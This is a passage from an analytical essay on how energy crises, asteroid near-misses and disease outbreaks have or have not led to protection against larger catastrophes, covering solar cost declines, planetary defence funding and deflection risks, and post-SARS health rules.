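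Emissions trading grew out of efforts to reduce acid rain. In 1990 Congress limited the total sulphur dioxide that American power plants could emit and let companies buy and sell permits within that limit. Companies that could cut pollution cheaply sold permits to those that could not. Emissions fell faster and at lower cost than many people had predicted. The European Union copied the method for carbon dioxide in 2005, even though the two gases do different kinds of harm.

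A government can't use either method to decide how much to cut. Londoners wanted less smoke because it was killing them, and Americans accepted limits on CFCs because they feared skin cancer. The environmental Kuznets curve depends on demands like these. People can satisfy them with smokeless fuel, a new refrigerant or a filter, but only some of those choices reduce greenhouse gases. Where a filter is enough to clear the air, someone still has to persuade people to pay to remove a greenhouse gas, even though they will never notice it.

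## Energy transitions begun for security, cost and health

A filter can clean the smoke from a power station, but it can't protect a country from losing its fuel supply. A government worried about imported oil has to find another source of energy or persuade people to burn less oil, and some alternatives emit almost no carbon dioxide.

More than half of the world's low-carbon electricity comes from dams and nuclear reactors, most of which have little to do with climate policy. Renewables supplied 33% of all electricity in 2025 and nuclear power just under 10%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). (Oil-importing countries founded the agency in 1974 to share oil in an emergency.) Dams supplied about 14% of all electricity, and governments built most of them for cheap power, irrigation or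 flood control. Most of today's reactors date from before 1992, when governments signed the first climate treaty. Wind and solar power, which make up most of the rest, arose from a mixture of motives.

### Three responses to the oil shock of 1973

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and some other supporters of Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

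Oil was France's largest source of electricity, and the country imported nearly all of its oil. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would get most of its electricity from nuclear power to depend less on foreign fuel. The government decided this without a debate in parliament. It planned about 80 reactors by 1985 and 170 by 2000, and the state electricity company installed 56 in 15 years.

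That turned out to be too many. By 1988 the reactors were producing only about 60% of what they could have, compared with 80 to 90% in countries that had built fewer. But when the price of oil collapsed in 1986, France had no reason to close them, because most of the cost of nuclear power is in construction. The reactors still produced about 68% of France's electricity in 2025. In 2019 they generated 379.5 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours). Coal plants emit about 0.9 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so producing the same amount from coal would have emitted about 340 million tonnes, roughly as much as all of France emitted that year. Gas plants would have emitted less than half of that.

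The effort to build more did not last as well. France connected only one new reactor to its grid between 2000 and 2025.

Denmark got about 90% of its energy from oil in 1973, and its government wanted to build nuclear reactors. Campaigners against nuclear power promoted wind as the alternative, and parliament dropped nuclear power from its plans in 1985. From 1979 the state paid 30% of the cost of a wind turbine, then reduced the subsidy in steps and ended it in 1989. Farmers and local cooperatives bought many of the early turbines. Danish companies also sold thousands to California, until tax credits there expired in the mid-1980s and several companies went bankrupt. One of them, Vestas, recovered and became one of the world's largest turbine makers.

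Wind supplied only about 2% of Danish electricity in 1990, though it now supplies more than half. Switching to coal was a faster response to the oil shock. Danish power companies converted their oil-fired plants, and by 1990 coal generated about 90% of the country's electricity. Denmark's effort to move away from oil therefore probably did the climate more harm than good in its first two decades.

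In November 1973, President Nixon announced Project Independence, a plan to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980. The country missed that target by decades, but the government began to pay for research on solar cells, which until then had mostly powered satellites. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, reports that the United States invested over a billion dollars in this research between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Almost all of the twenty most important improvements in solar cells date from that decade. Federal support then waned under President Reagan, according to MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy.

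Japan, which also imported nearly all its oil, started a national solar research programme in 1974. Its electronics companies put solar cells in calculators and watches, where they appealed to customers whatever the price of oil because they spared them changing the battery. Nemet credits such products, along with remote telephone equipment and houses far from the grid, with keeping the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy was cheap and few governments were interested. In 1994 Japan began to subsidise rooftop solar panels, and it lowered the subsidy on a schedule to zero over ten years, so companies could estimate the size of the market before they built a factory.

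Cheap oil weakened all of these efforts, but it did not undo what people had built or learned. France kept its reactors, and Denmark kept engineers who knew how to make turbines. American research remained useful to companies in other countries even after the US government had lost interest.

### How solar power became cheap

In 1990, all the world's solar panels together had less capacity than one French reactor. In 2025, solar panels generated about 2,800 TWh, over 8% of the world's electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). That is about seven times the output of France's reactors.

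The difference is mainly due to price. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever installed has doubled. This percentage is the *learning rate*. If r is the learning rate, the price after d doublings is

new price = old price × (1 − r)^d

According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the world had 0.3 megawatts of solar panels in 1976, at $106 per watt, and 578,553 megawatts in 2019, at $0.38 per watt. Capacity grew 1.9 million times, or about 21 doublings, while the price fell to 1/281 of its 1976 level. Each doubling therefore divided the price by 281^(1/20.9), or 1.31, so the learning rate, the percentage fall in price per doubling, was 24%. (The page gives 19.3% because of an error in the last step.) The average across many studies is 20%.

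*Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world had nearly 3 million megawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2025. Capacity had doubled another 2.4 times, so at a learning rate of 20% the price should have fallen to $0.38 × 0.8^2.4, or about $0.22 per watt. But Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly $0.10 per watt, partly because they could make far more than buyers wanted.

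The early doublings of solar capacity cost the least. In 1976, buyers could double the world's capacity for at most $32 million (0.3 million watts at $106 each). In 2019, doubling it would have cost up to $218 billion. A small group with an unusual need could therefore lower the price a lot early on, though nobody would have bought those panels to reduce emissions. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American space programme and military made up more than half of the market. They paid over $200 per kilowatt-hour because satellites had few other sources of power.

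*How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) traces what happened next through interviews with 75 people in 18 countries. The main contributions came from the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China, in that order. In 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the world market. Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, built much larger factories to supply it, and from 2013 China was also the largest buyer.

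Climate did motivate some of these buyers. The German law named climate protection among its aims, and many of the households that bought panels cared about the environment. Germany might have had no panels affordable enough to subsidise if satellites, calculators and the oil shock had not come first. Concern for the climate may then have spread panels beyond calculators and remote houses much sooner. In China, local governments wanted factories and jobs. Their subsidies lowered prices but also drove many inventive competitors out of business, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020).

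A falling price and growing sales do not prove that the sales caused the fall, because people also buy more of something when it becomes cheaper. Our World in Data describes a study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer that avoids this problem by looking at American weapons in the Second World War. The army bought more weapons because of the war, whatever they cost, and prices still fell faster as production grew. "Learning" is a misleading name for what happened with solar panels, because Nemet found that practice on the production line mattered little. Nearly all of the price fall he studied came from larger factories, more efficient cells and cheaper silicon. Buyers still helped, because large factories depend on large sales, but governments also had to pay for the research behind better cells.

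Solar power took six decades to become cheap. In the Hear This Idea interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, Nemet said that an earlier push might have made it cheap 15 to 20 years sooner. Some of the delay came from relying on security as a motive, which faded when oil became cheap, even though carbon dioxide kept building up.

### Coal and gas are secure too

Other countries also turned to coal, as Denmark had. In 1978 the US Congress barred new power plants from using oil or natural gas as their main fuel, which left coal as the obvious choice until Congress repealed the law in 1987. The IEA's members agreed in 1979 to burn more coal and to stop building most kinds of oil-fired power plant. Congress had also approved an oil pipeline across Alaska within weeks of the 1973 embargo, and high prices made it profitable to drill in the North Sea. These changes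 made importing countries more secure, but they all relied on fossil fuels.

Europe faced a similar choice after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and under 20% by 2024. European governments bought liquefied gas from the United States and Qatar, and Germany opened its first terminal for it ten months after the invasion. Several countries also restarted old coal plants. Coal-fired generation in the EU rose by about 7% in 2022, partly because drought had reduced hydropower and many French reactors were closed for repairs. Coal-fired generation then fell by about a quarter in 2023.

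Meanwhile, Europeans were installing solar panels at a record rate. In 2025 wind and solar supplied 30% of the EU's electricity, more than fossil fuels for the first time, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. Climate Action Tracker's *Never let an energy crisis go to waste* argues that governments around the world responded to the pandemic and the invasion by supporting renewables and fossil fuels at the same time, which stabilised emissions without changing the structure of the energy system. This seems too harsh for European electricity. It fits the world as a whole better, since demand for coal has grown 50% faster than demand for gas since 2019, mainly because of China, according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*.

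A rough calculation shows how much the mixture matters. A gas plant emits about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so replacing it with coal adds 0.5 kg, while replacing it with solar or wind saves 0.4 kg. If a country loses its gas and replaces a share s of it with solar and wind and the rest with coal, emissions fall only if

0.4s > 0.5(1 − s), or s > 56%

A country that replaced half of its lost gas with solar power could have a record year for renewables and still have higher emissions than before.

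### What the crises of 2025 and 2026 did to investment

In May 2025, about a week before the owner of a coal plant in Michigan planned to close it, the US Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open, saying the region faced an emergency shortage of electricity. American coal use rose by 10% that year, although the IEA attributes this to expensive gas and growing demand for electricity.

A much larger shock came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas normally passes. By November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026).

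Gabbatiss (2026), in *How 60 nations have responded to the global energy crisis*, counted 185 government measures in the first month or so of the energy crisis. The most common was a cut in fuel taxes, which encourages people to keep burning fuel. At least eight countries planned to use more coal or to reconsider giving it up. They mostly did this by running existing plants harder or closing them later, as South Korea did with three. Other governments, including those of India and Britain, stressed the need for more clean power. In Vietnam, a large company asked to replace a planned gas plant with renewables, while the government considered building more coal plants, according to Sxcoal's *Renewables surge as Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy mix*.

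The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) gives the following forecasts of investment:

| | Expected investment in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grids | Nearly $550 billion | Up nearly 20% in a year |
| Solar power | $365 billion | Growth in renewables as a whole has slowed |
| Nuclear power | Over $80 billion | Continuing to recover |
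| Oil | Under $500 billion | Third yearly fall in a row |
| Natural gas | $330 billion | Highest in a decade |
| Coal | $180 billion | Highest since 2012 |

Not all of this is a response to the crisis. China accounts for almost 70% of spending on coal supply, and companies were already planning many of the gas projects before the war. Oil investment is falling despite high prices, because new wells take years and nobody knows how long the prices will last. Spending on renewables is fairly flat, partly because of the previous crisis. PV Tech's *Iran energy crisis to ‘reshape’ energy investment* (2026) explains that Europe added so much solar and wind power after 2022 that its grids can't take another surge, so money is going into grids and batteries first.

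The effect on emissions is mixed so far. In countries that publish data almost immediately, electricity generation from gas was 4% lower in the first month of the closure than a year earlier, and generation from coal did not rise, according to CREA's *Global fossil power generation fell after the Hormuz closure*. Solar and wind power made up the difference. But the IEA expects emissions from electricity to rise by 1% over the whole of 2026, partly because some countries in Asia and Europe have switched from gas to coal, and partly because of the weather.

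Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, says that security has replaced environmental concern as the main reason countries build renewables. He was presenting a forecast that the world will add almost 4,800 gigawatts of renewable capacity from 2026 to 2031, as described in WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026). This is nearly 60% more than in the previous six years, but it averages only about 800 gigawatts a year, which implies that additions will stay close to the record set in 2025. The larger change is in location, as growth is slowing in China and speeding up in India, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, where more countries have reason to worry about their imports.

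Even there, it is too early to say how much difference the crisis has made. CGS (2026), a research centre at the University of Maryland, finds that many countries are adopting renewables and electric vehicles faster, but says that establishing the cause may take more data over a longer period. Cheap solar panels were already spreading quickly in some of these countries. Pakistan's solar boom began well before the war and has avoided more than $12 billion of fuel imports since 2020, according to McDowell News' *Renewables wake-up call*.

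### The quickest and nearest remedy

A government that is short of fuel wants the fastest available supply, preferably from within its own borders. It can run an existing coal plant harder within days and open a floating gas terminal within a year, but a new reactor usually takes more than five years. How quickly a source becomes available doesn't depend on how much carbon dioxide it emits, so fear of a shortage protects the climate only when the quick local remedy is also clean. Whether fuel shortages and climate change share a remedy can change over time. In 1973 nobody could have replaced much oil with solar panels at any price. In 2026 a household in Lahore can install them in a few days, and they may provide the cheapest electricity it can buy.

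Concern for energy security can favor coal as well as solar power in a country that has both. India has plenty of sunshine and coal, and a blockade cannot cut off either. In its outlook for 2026, the IEA expects solar and nuclear power to gain most from the search for domestic energy, but warns that Asian countries with large coal reserves may rely on coal for longer. Anews reports that the agency expects 2.5 to 2.9 °C of warming under existing or announced policies.

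These mistakes are partly reversible because an energy system changes gradually. A coal plant that runs for one extra winter adds to total carbon dioxide but doesn't decide the outcome, and Europe burned much less coal the following year. Gradual change also gave satellites, calculators, oil shocks and climate policy time to support solar cells one after another over sixty years. By contrast, protection against a single irreversible event has to be ready beforehand.

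## Asteroids: small impacts, planetary defence and borrowed technology

If a small event can prepare people for one that ends civilisation, asteroids should be the easiest case. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres wide, but apart from its size, it was much the same kind of object as the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk. Astronomers can also estimate how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth.

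Most of the figures below come from the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and those for Chelyabinsk from the physicist Mark Boslough (2024). A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 0.015 megatons.

| Asteroid | Energy in megatons | Average time between impacts | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelyabinsk, 20 m | 0.5 | 50 years | Broken windows, injuries |
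| Tunguska (Siberia, 1908), 30–60 m | 3–20 | 500–2,000 years | A city destroyed |
| 140 m | 300 | 30,000 years | A region devastated |
| 1 km | 100,000 | 700,000 years | Perhaps a global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million | 100 million years | Mass extinction |

The intervals between asteroid impacts are only roughly known. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated 5 million asteroids, three of which hit the Earth, and estimated from these results that an asteroid of at least 140 metres strikes about every 11,000 years. Earlier estimates ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 years. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (Nesvorný and Roig, 2017) calculated that asteroids over 10 kilometres wide hit once every one to two billion years.

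Boslough knows of no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. Yet in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro put the average at about 3,000 deaths a year, because an impact that kills 1.5 billion people might happen once every 500,000 years. The estimate is very approximate, but it shows that people can learn little about the danger by counting past victims. As in Posner's calculation, most of the expected deaths come from asteroids one to a few kilometres wide.

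### The search for the largest asteroids came first

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Their main evidence was a thin layer of clay from that time, rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. The philosopher William MacAskill recounts that the danger from asteroids still had what the astronomer Clark Chapman called a "giggle factor". In 1990, a year after an asteroid passed close to the Earth, Congress asked NASA to study how to search for others. The study proposed spending a total of $300 million on six new telescopes that would find more than 95% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide within 30 years, but NASA never built them.

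In July 1994, more than 20 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and one of them left a dark scar about as wide as the Earth. People could see the scars through ordinary telescopes for months. David Levy, one of the comet's discoverers, said the collision "killed off the giggle factor". The House of Representatives asked NASA for a search that year, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years, mostly with existing telescopes.

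By 2010, astronomers had found nearly 85% of an estimated 940 such asteroids, and none of those found will hit the Earth in the next century. MacAskill puts the share found more recently at 93%, and at more than 98% for asteroids at least ten kilometres wide. He reports that the search reduced the estimated chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike from about 1 in 200 million a year to less than 1 in 15 billion. The search didn't change any asteroid's path, but if one had been on course to hit the Earth, people would probably have had decades to prepare.

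Astronomers had good reasons to start with the largest asteroids, which accounted for most of the expected deaths and were the easiest to find because they were the brightest and fewest. The search began without an asteroid first destroying a city, so it supports Wiener's case for arguing directly, as the early limits on CFCs did.

But these astronomers had physical evidence as well as theory. They could count craters on the Moon, date the clay layer and show the public a collision on Jupiter. People who warn about engineered pandemics can't show the public one happening safely elsewhere. The search also cost only about $4 million a year, less than employees at NASA headquarters spent on travel. Baum could point out that it was worth the money even without counting benefits to the far future. If protection could prevent all 3,000 expected deaths a year, it would be worth $150 million a year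 even at $50,000 per life, the low value Posner used for his largest asteroid.

### What made NASA's budget grow

In December 2004, astronomers found that Apophis, an asteroid about 300 metres wide, had a small but worrying chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, though they soon ruled that out. A year later, Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the work. NASA spent hardly more on the search for the next five years than it had before, and it missed the deadline.

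The money came later, as Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, and NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) show:

| Fiscal year | Planetary defence budget | What NASA was planning or building |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | Searches from the ground |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | A trip by astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | A mission to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
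| 2019 | $157 million | DART, a spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope to find asteroids |
| 2028 (planned) | $81 million | Operations after NEO Surveyor's launch |

Dreier, who follows space policy for The Planetary Society, links the first two increases to human spaceflight. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and chose an asteroid as a destination instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. Dreier says the White House had already settled on its request for the 2014 increase before the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013. The explosion may still have helped in Congress, which had yet to approve the money, although Congress had also provided the full amount requested in each of the two previous years.

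A local motive helped DART get funded. Congress began paying for it in 2017, before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory in charge of DART was finishing a probe to the Sun and had no planetary mission of its own to follow it. NEO Surveyor, a telescope meant to find asteroids that might need deflecting, struggled for years to get funding, partly because it had to compete with missions designed purely for science. As a result, NASA tested how to deflect an asteroid years before it could launch the telescope.

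Motives like these, which Baum would expect to bring funding for protection, brought it for particular projects but not for a steadily growing programme. Excluding NEO Surveyor, NASA's planetary defence budget was $41 million in 2024, about the same as the whole budget ten years earlier, before adjusting for inflation. NASA plans to keep this part at roughly $40 million through 2028.

Close approaches and explosions had more influence on policy. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* concludes that external events drive policy, while internal ones drive funding. For example, experts had worked for years on plans for two international groups, one to share warnings about asteroids and one to plan deflection missions. A UN committee was meeting in Vienna to discuss these plans when the asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, and the General Assembly welcomed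 them in December 2013. Having a proposal ready is one of the conditions for turning a disaster into protection.

NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. Its inspector general had complained in 2014 that a single official was managing a loosely organised set of projects. Later in 2016, the US government issued a national strategy for preparing for impacts, which Aerospace America presents as part of the reaction to Chelyabinsk. From 2018, planetary defence had its own budget line, so its missions no longer had to win scientific competitions.

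### A 3% chance in 2025

In December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 40 and 90 metres wide, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. By February 2025, astronomers had estimated its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 at about 3%, the highest they had recorded for an asteroid of that size. Within days, more observations lowered the estimate to almost zero.

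The estimate rose and then collapsed because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid could be. When they know an asteroid's path only roughly, they calculate a long stretch of space where it could be on the day. If the stretch is 400,000 kilometres long, the Earth, which is almost 13,000 kilometres wide, takes up about 3% of it. Better observations shorten the stretch, so the Earth's share grows until, usually, the Earth turns out to lie outside it. People who see several such alarms pass without an impact might decide that astronomers exaggerate, even though the astronomers were right each time.

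The alarm's effect on spending is hard to see. The Space Review reports that at a House hearing in 2025, Representative George Whitesides asked whether NASA should spend more on asteroid defence. The White House was proposing to cut planetary science by nearly a third, but its request for planetary defence was slightly above the 2024 level. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that the White House requested $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope and Congress provided $300 million. The alarm may have made legislators more generous, but engineers were already building the telescope, and the budget year was due to be one of its most expensive.

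### What planetary defence borrowed

The US military watches the atmosphere for missile launches and nuclear explosions, and its sensors also detect asteroids exploding there. NASA scientists used 20 years of this data to map large fireballs, according to Universe Today's *We Are Not Alone*. Peter Brown and colleagues used similar records to count about 60 asteroids up to 20 metres across, according to Centauri Dreams. *Perspectives on the Near-Earth Object Impact Hazard After Chelyabinsk* reports that such work led researchers to conclude that impacts by objects tens of metres wide are several times more common than they had thought.

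Weapons research helped in other ways. Scientists base their estimates of impact damage partly on nuclear tests. A 1968 study examined whether nuclear explosions could raise waves big enough to destroy submarines, and found that the waves would probably break far from shore. Decades later, researchers used this result to argue that an asteroid landing in the ocean might do less damage to coasts than people feared. The US Air Force also helped pay for LINEAR, which found more near-Earth asteroids than any other search between 1997 and 2004.

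The Clementine probe was a more direct attempt to reuse military technology. The Defense Department developed it with NASA to test small, light sensors designed for missile defence. Time's *Look Out*, written before the launch, describes it as practice for inspecting a dangerous asteroid. Clementine mapped the Moon in 1994, but a software fault used up its fuel before it could reach the asteroid Geographos.

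Astronomers also search for asteroids with telescopes built for science. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile repeatedly photographs the southern sky to study dark matter and anything that moves or changes, including exploding stars and asteroids. NASA launched the WISE space telescope in 2009 to map the sky in infrared light and later used it to look for asteroids.

Planetary defence has in turn helped science. Telescopes that NASA funds to look for dangerous asteroids found the first and third known visitors from other star systems, 'Oumuamua in 2017 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025. Scientists are also learning how small asteroids hold together from DART and the spacecraft that followed it.

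### Would any of this stop a ten-kilometre object?

In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft, which weighed about half a tonne, hit the asteroid Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in the time it takes to complete an orbit as a success. The impact shortened that time by 33 minutes, because the rock it threw off acted like rocket exhaust and pushed Dimorphos harder than the spacecraft did.

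The crash changed the speed of Dimorphos by about 2.7 millimetres a second. If Dimorphos were travelling alone, that would move it roughly 85 kilometres off its original path in a year. A ten-kilometre asteroid of the same density has about 290,000 times the mass:

(10,000 ÷ 151)³ ≈ 290,000

The same crash would therefore move it only about 30 centimetres in a year. To be sure of a miss, people might have to move it 6,400 kilometres, the radius of the Earth. (The asteroid's orbit around the Sun can multiply a small push several times, but nowhere near enough.)

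For large asteroids, the National Research Council lists nuclear explosions as the main method of deflection and says these need years to decades of warning. The surveys would probably provide that warning for an asteroid, but they would not for a *long-period comet*, which takes more than 200 years to orbit the Sun. Such a comet spends nearly all its time too far away to see, so astronomers might discover it only months or a few years before it hit. Moving a ten-kilometre object by the radius of the Earth in six months would take tens of millions of crashes like DART's.

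| Tool | Ten-kilometre asteroid | Ten-kilometre long-period comet |
|---|---|---|
| Military fireball sensors | No help | No help |
| Survey telescopes | Probably decades of warning | Months or a few years of warning |
| Sensors like Clementine's | Could guide a spacecraft to it | Could do so if the spacecraft were ready |
| Crashing a spacecraft into it | Far too weak | Far too weak |
| Nuclear explosives | Might work with enough warning | Might work if people prepared in advance |
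| Food stockpiles | Could save some people | Could save some people |

Most of the tools needed for small impacts are useless here. The main exception is telescopes, which work best for asteroids. The National Research Council expects long-period comets to make up a larger share of the remaining risk now that astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids, and perhaps most of it once they have also found the asteroids over 140 metres.

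Marks (2022) argues in *The Worst Case* that governments have drawn the wrong conclusion from the success of the search for asteroids. They now concentrate on asteroids of about Tunguska's size because those are the most likely to hit, but a comet able to end civilisation could appear at any time. It might reach the Earth within a year of its discovery, and building a mission from scratch would take much longer. Marks wants governments to keep nuclear explosives ready for such a comet. Boslough also sees attention moving towards smaller asteroids, but considers this justified because they make up a growing share of the danger that telescopes can still find.

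Whether a comet defence is worth paying for depends on how much of the impact danger comes from comets. The National Research Council cites an estimate that comets caused less than 1% of the total risk before the surveys began, while Sagan and Ostro thought they might cause as much as a quarter of the serious risk. Out of 3,000 expected deaths a year, comets would account for at most 30 on the first estimate and up to 750 on the second. At $7 million per life, the value Shulman and Thornley used, perfect protection would be worth up to $210 million or about $5 billion a year, respectively. Concern for people alive today could therefore justify a serious effort in principle, but no small comet impact has led anyone to ask for one, and nobody knows whether the defence would work.

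### Sagan and Ostro's warning

Sagan and Ostro supported the search for asteroids but opposed developing the means to deflect them before anyone had found a threat, because people who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. With known orbits and powerful rockets, a small number of nuclear weapons could destroy global civilisation, and they knew of no other way for so few to do so.

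In 1994, astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide, and perhaps one a century would pass close enough to be pushed into the Earth. One candidate, 1991 OA, would need explosions totalling only about 60 megatons when it came near in 2070. Sagan and Ostro expected the survey to raise the number of known asteroids to about 2,000, so a suitable one would pass about every five years. They feared that one might be pushed into the Earth by terrorists, careless technicians or a ruler like Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure in 1945.

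According to Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance*, Sagan illustrated the danger with the ancient Sicilian city of Camarina. Its people drained a marsh to improve their health, and their enemies then marched across the dry ground and destroyed the city.

Sagan and Ostro put the natural chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact at about 1 in 5,000 per century. If the chance of someone using a deflection system to cause such an impact were higher than that, even a perfect system would do more harm than good. The survey has since strengthened their case. If astronomers have ruled out 93% of the large asteroids, the remaining chance is about 1 in 70,000 per century, so a much smaller risk of misuse would outweigh the benefit. Waiting to build a system would add little risk, because the survey would probably reveal a dangerous asteroid decades before it hit.

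Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that asteroids make very poor weapons. An attacker has to hit the Earth, while a defender can push the asteroid anywhere else. Everyone could see the asteroid coming for months, and other countries might deflect it. The effects of the impact would also reach the attacker's own country. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons cheaper and easier to make.

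These are strong reasons to think that governments would not plan such an attack, but they are less reassuring about accidents, or about a ruler who already has rockets and nuclear weapons and doesn't care who survives. Sagan and Ostro had also considered the difficulty of aiming and thought it would not make the task many times harder. Even an honest attempt to deflect an asteroid could endanger other countries. Marks cites the former astronaut Rusty Schweickart, who pointed out that a deflection moves the expected point of impact across the Earth's surface before the asteroid is on course to miss the planet. If the United States tried to save itself and the mission failed halfway, the asteroid might hit Moscow.

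The argument for waiting is much weaker for comets, because there would be no time to build anything after discovering one. Sagan and Ostro accepted this, but thought a defence against comets was beyond the world's means and would bring even less acceptable risks. DART's method mostly avoids the dilemma because it would move a kilometre-wide asteroid only about 300 metres in a year. This small effect makes it relatively safe to develop, but also means it can't protect anyone from the largest objects. People who start with small impacts and work up will eventually reach a size that requires nuclear weapons, and their experience won't help them decide whether to keep those weapons ready.

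### Surveys and missions in late 2026

About 25,000 near-Earth asteroids are at least 140 metres wide, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. NASA plans to launch the NEO Surveyor space telescope in September 2027. It will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can find dark ones, and it will look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground usually can. A House committee has recommended at least $283.7 million for the telescope in the 2027 budget, compared with the $305.5 million NASA had planned, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*.

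The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has reached Dimorphos and sent back its first close pictures of the damage from DART's impact. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes a crater across the whole width of the asteroid, which is now tumbling as it orbits its larger companion, Didymos. Hundreds of boulders a few metres wide circle the pair. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART would leave a crater, change the asteroid's shape or do neither, and it did both. Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid* adds that DART also slightly changed the pair's path around the Sun, which NASA announced in March.

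These surprises came from an asteroid that threatened nobody. By hitting it deliberately, engineers could learn by trial and error without waiting for a disaster. All-or-nothing threats rarely allow this. In January 2027 Hera will release two small satellites, one of which will use radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time. ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) adds that the agency is planning a mission to Apophis, which will pass safely about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth on 13 April 2029.

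None of these missions is designed for a large comet. The closest thing to practice is Comet Interceptor, another European science mission, which will wait in space until astronomers find a suitable comet for it to fly past. It will carry cameras and other instruments but nothing that could move a comet. Its purpose is to show scientists what an untouched comet looks like, but engineers will also learn how to reach one at short notice.

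## Pandemics and nuclear war: what outbreaks and crises changed

Engineers could practise asteroid deflection on Dimorphos because it posed no threat to Earth. Nobody can safely release a dangerous virus or fight a small nuclear war for practice, but epidemics and nuclear crises keep happening, and so far humanity has survived them. If repeated warnings are enough to produce protection, we should see evidence of it in the history of both.

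### What four outbreaks left behind

SARS, a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in late 2002. Chinese officials concealed it for months, and it spread to nearly 30 countries and killed 774 people. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had decided in 1995 to revise them but made slow progress until SARS. Under the version they adopted in 2005, a government must report within 24 hours any event it judges could become an international emergency, and WHO can follow up news reports and rumours without waiting for the government.

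The new rules helped when COVID-19 appeared. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff saw reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan and asked China about them. WHO declared an international emergency a month later, but most governments did little until March. Countries had promised that by 2012 they would have the laboratories and staff to detect outbreaks, but by 2014 only 64 had told WHO that they had them.

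Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. Scientists had shown in 2005 that a vaccine protected monkeys, but no company expected to earn enough from it to pay for large trials. By the time a trial in Guinea showed that it worked in people, the epidemic was nearly over. In 2017 several governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines that companies would not develop on their own. CEPI soon helped fund a vaccine at Oxford University against MERS, another coronavirus. Researchers there used the same method to produce a COVID-19 vaccine within a year.

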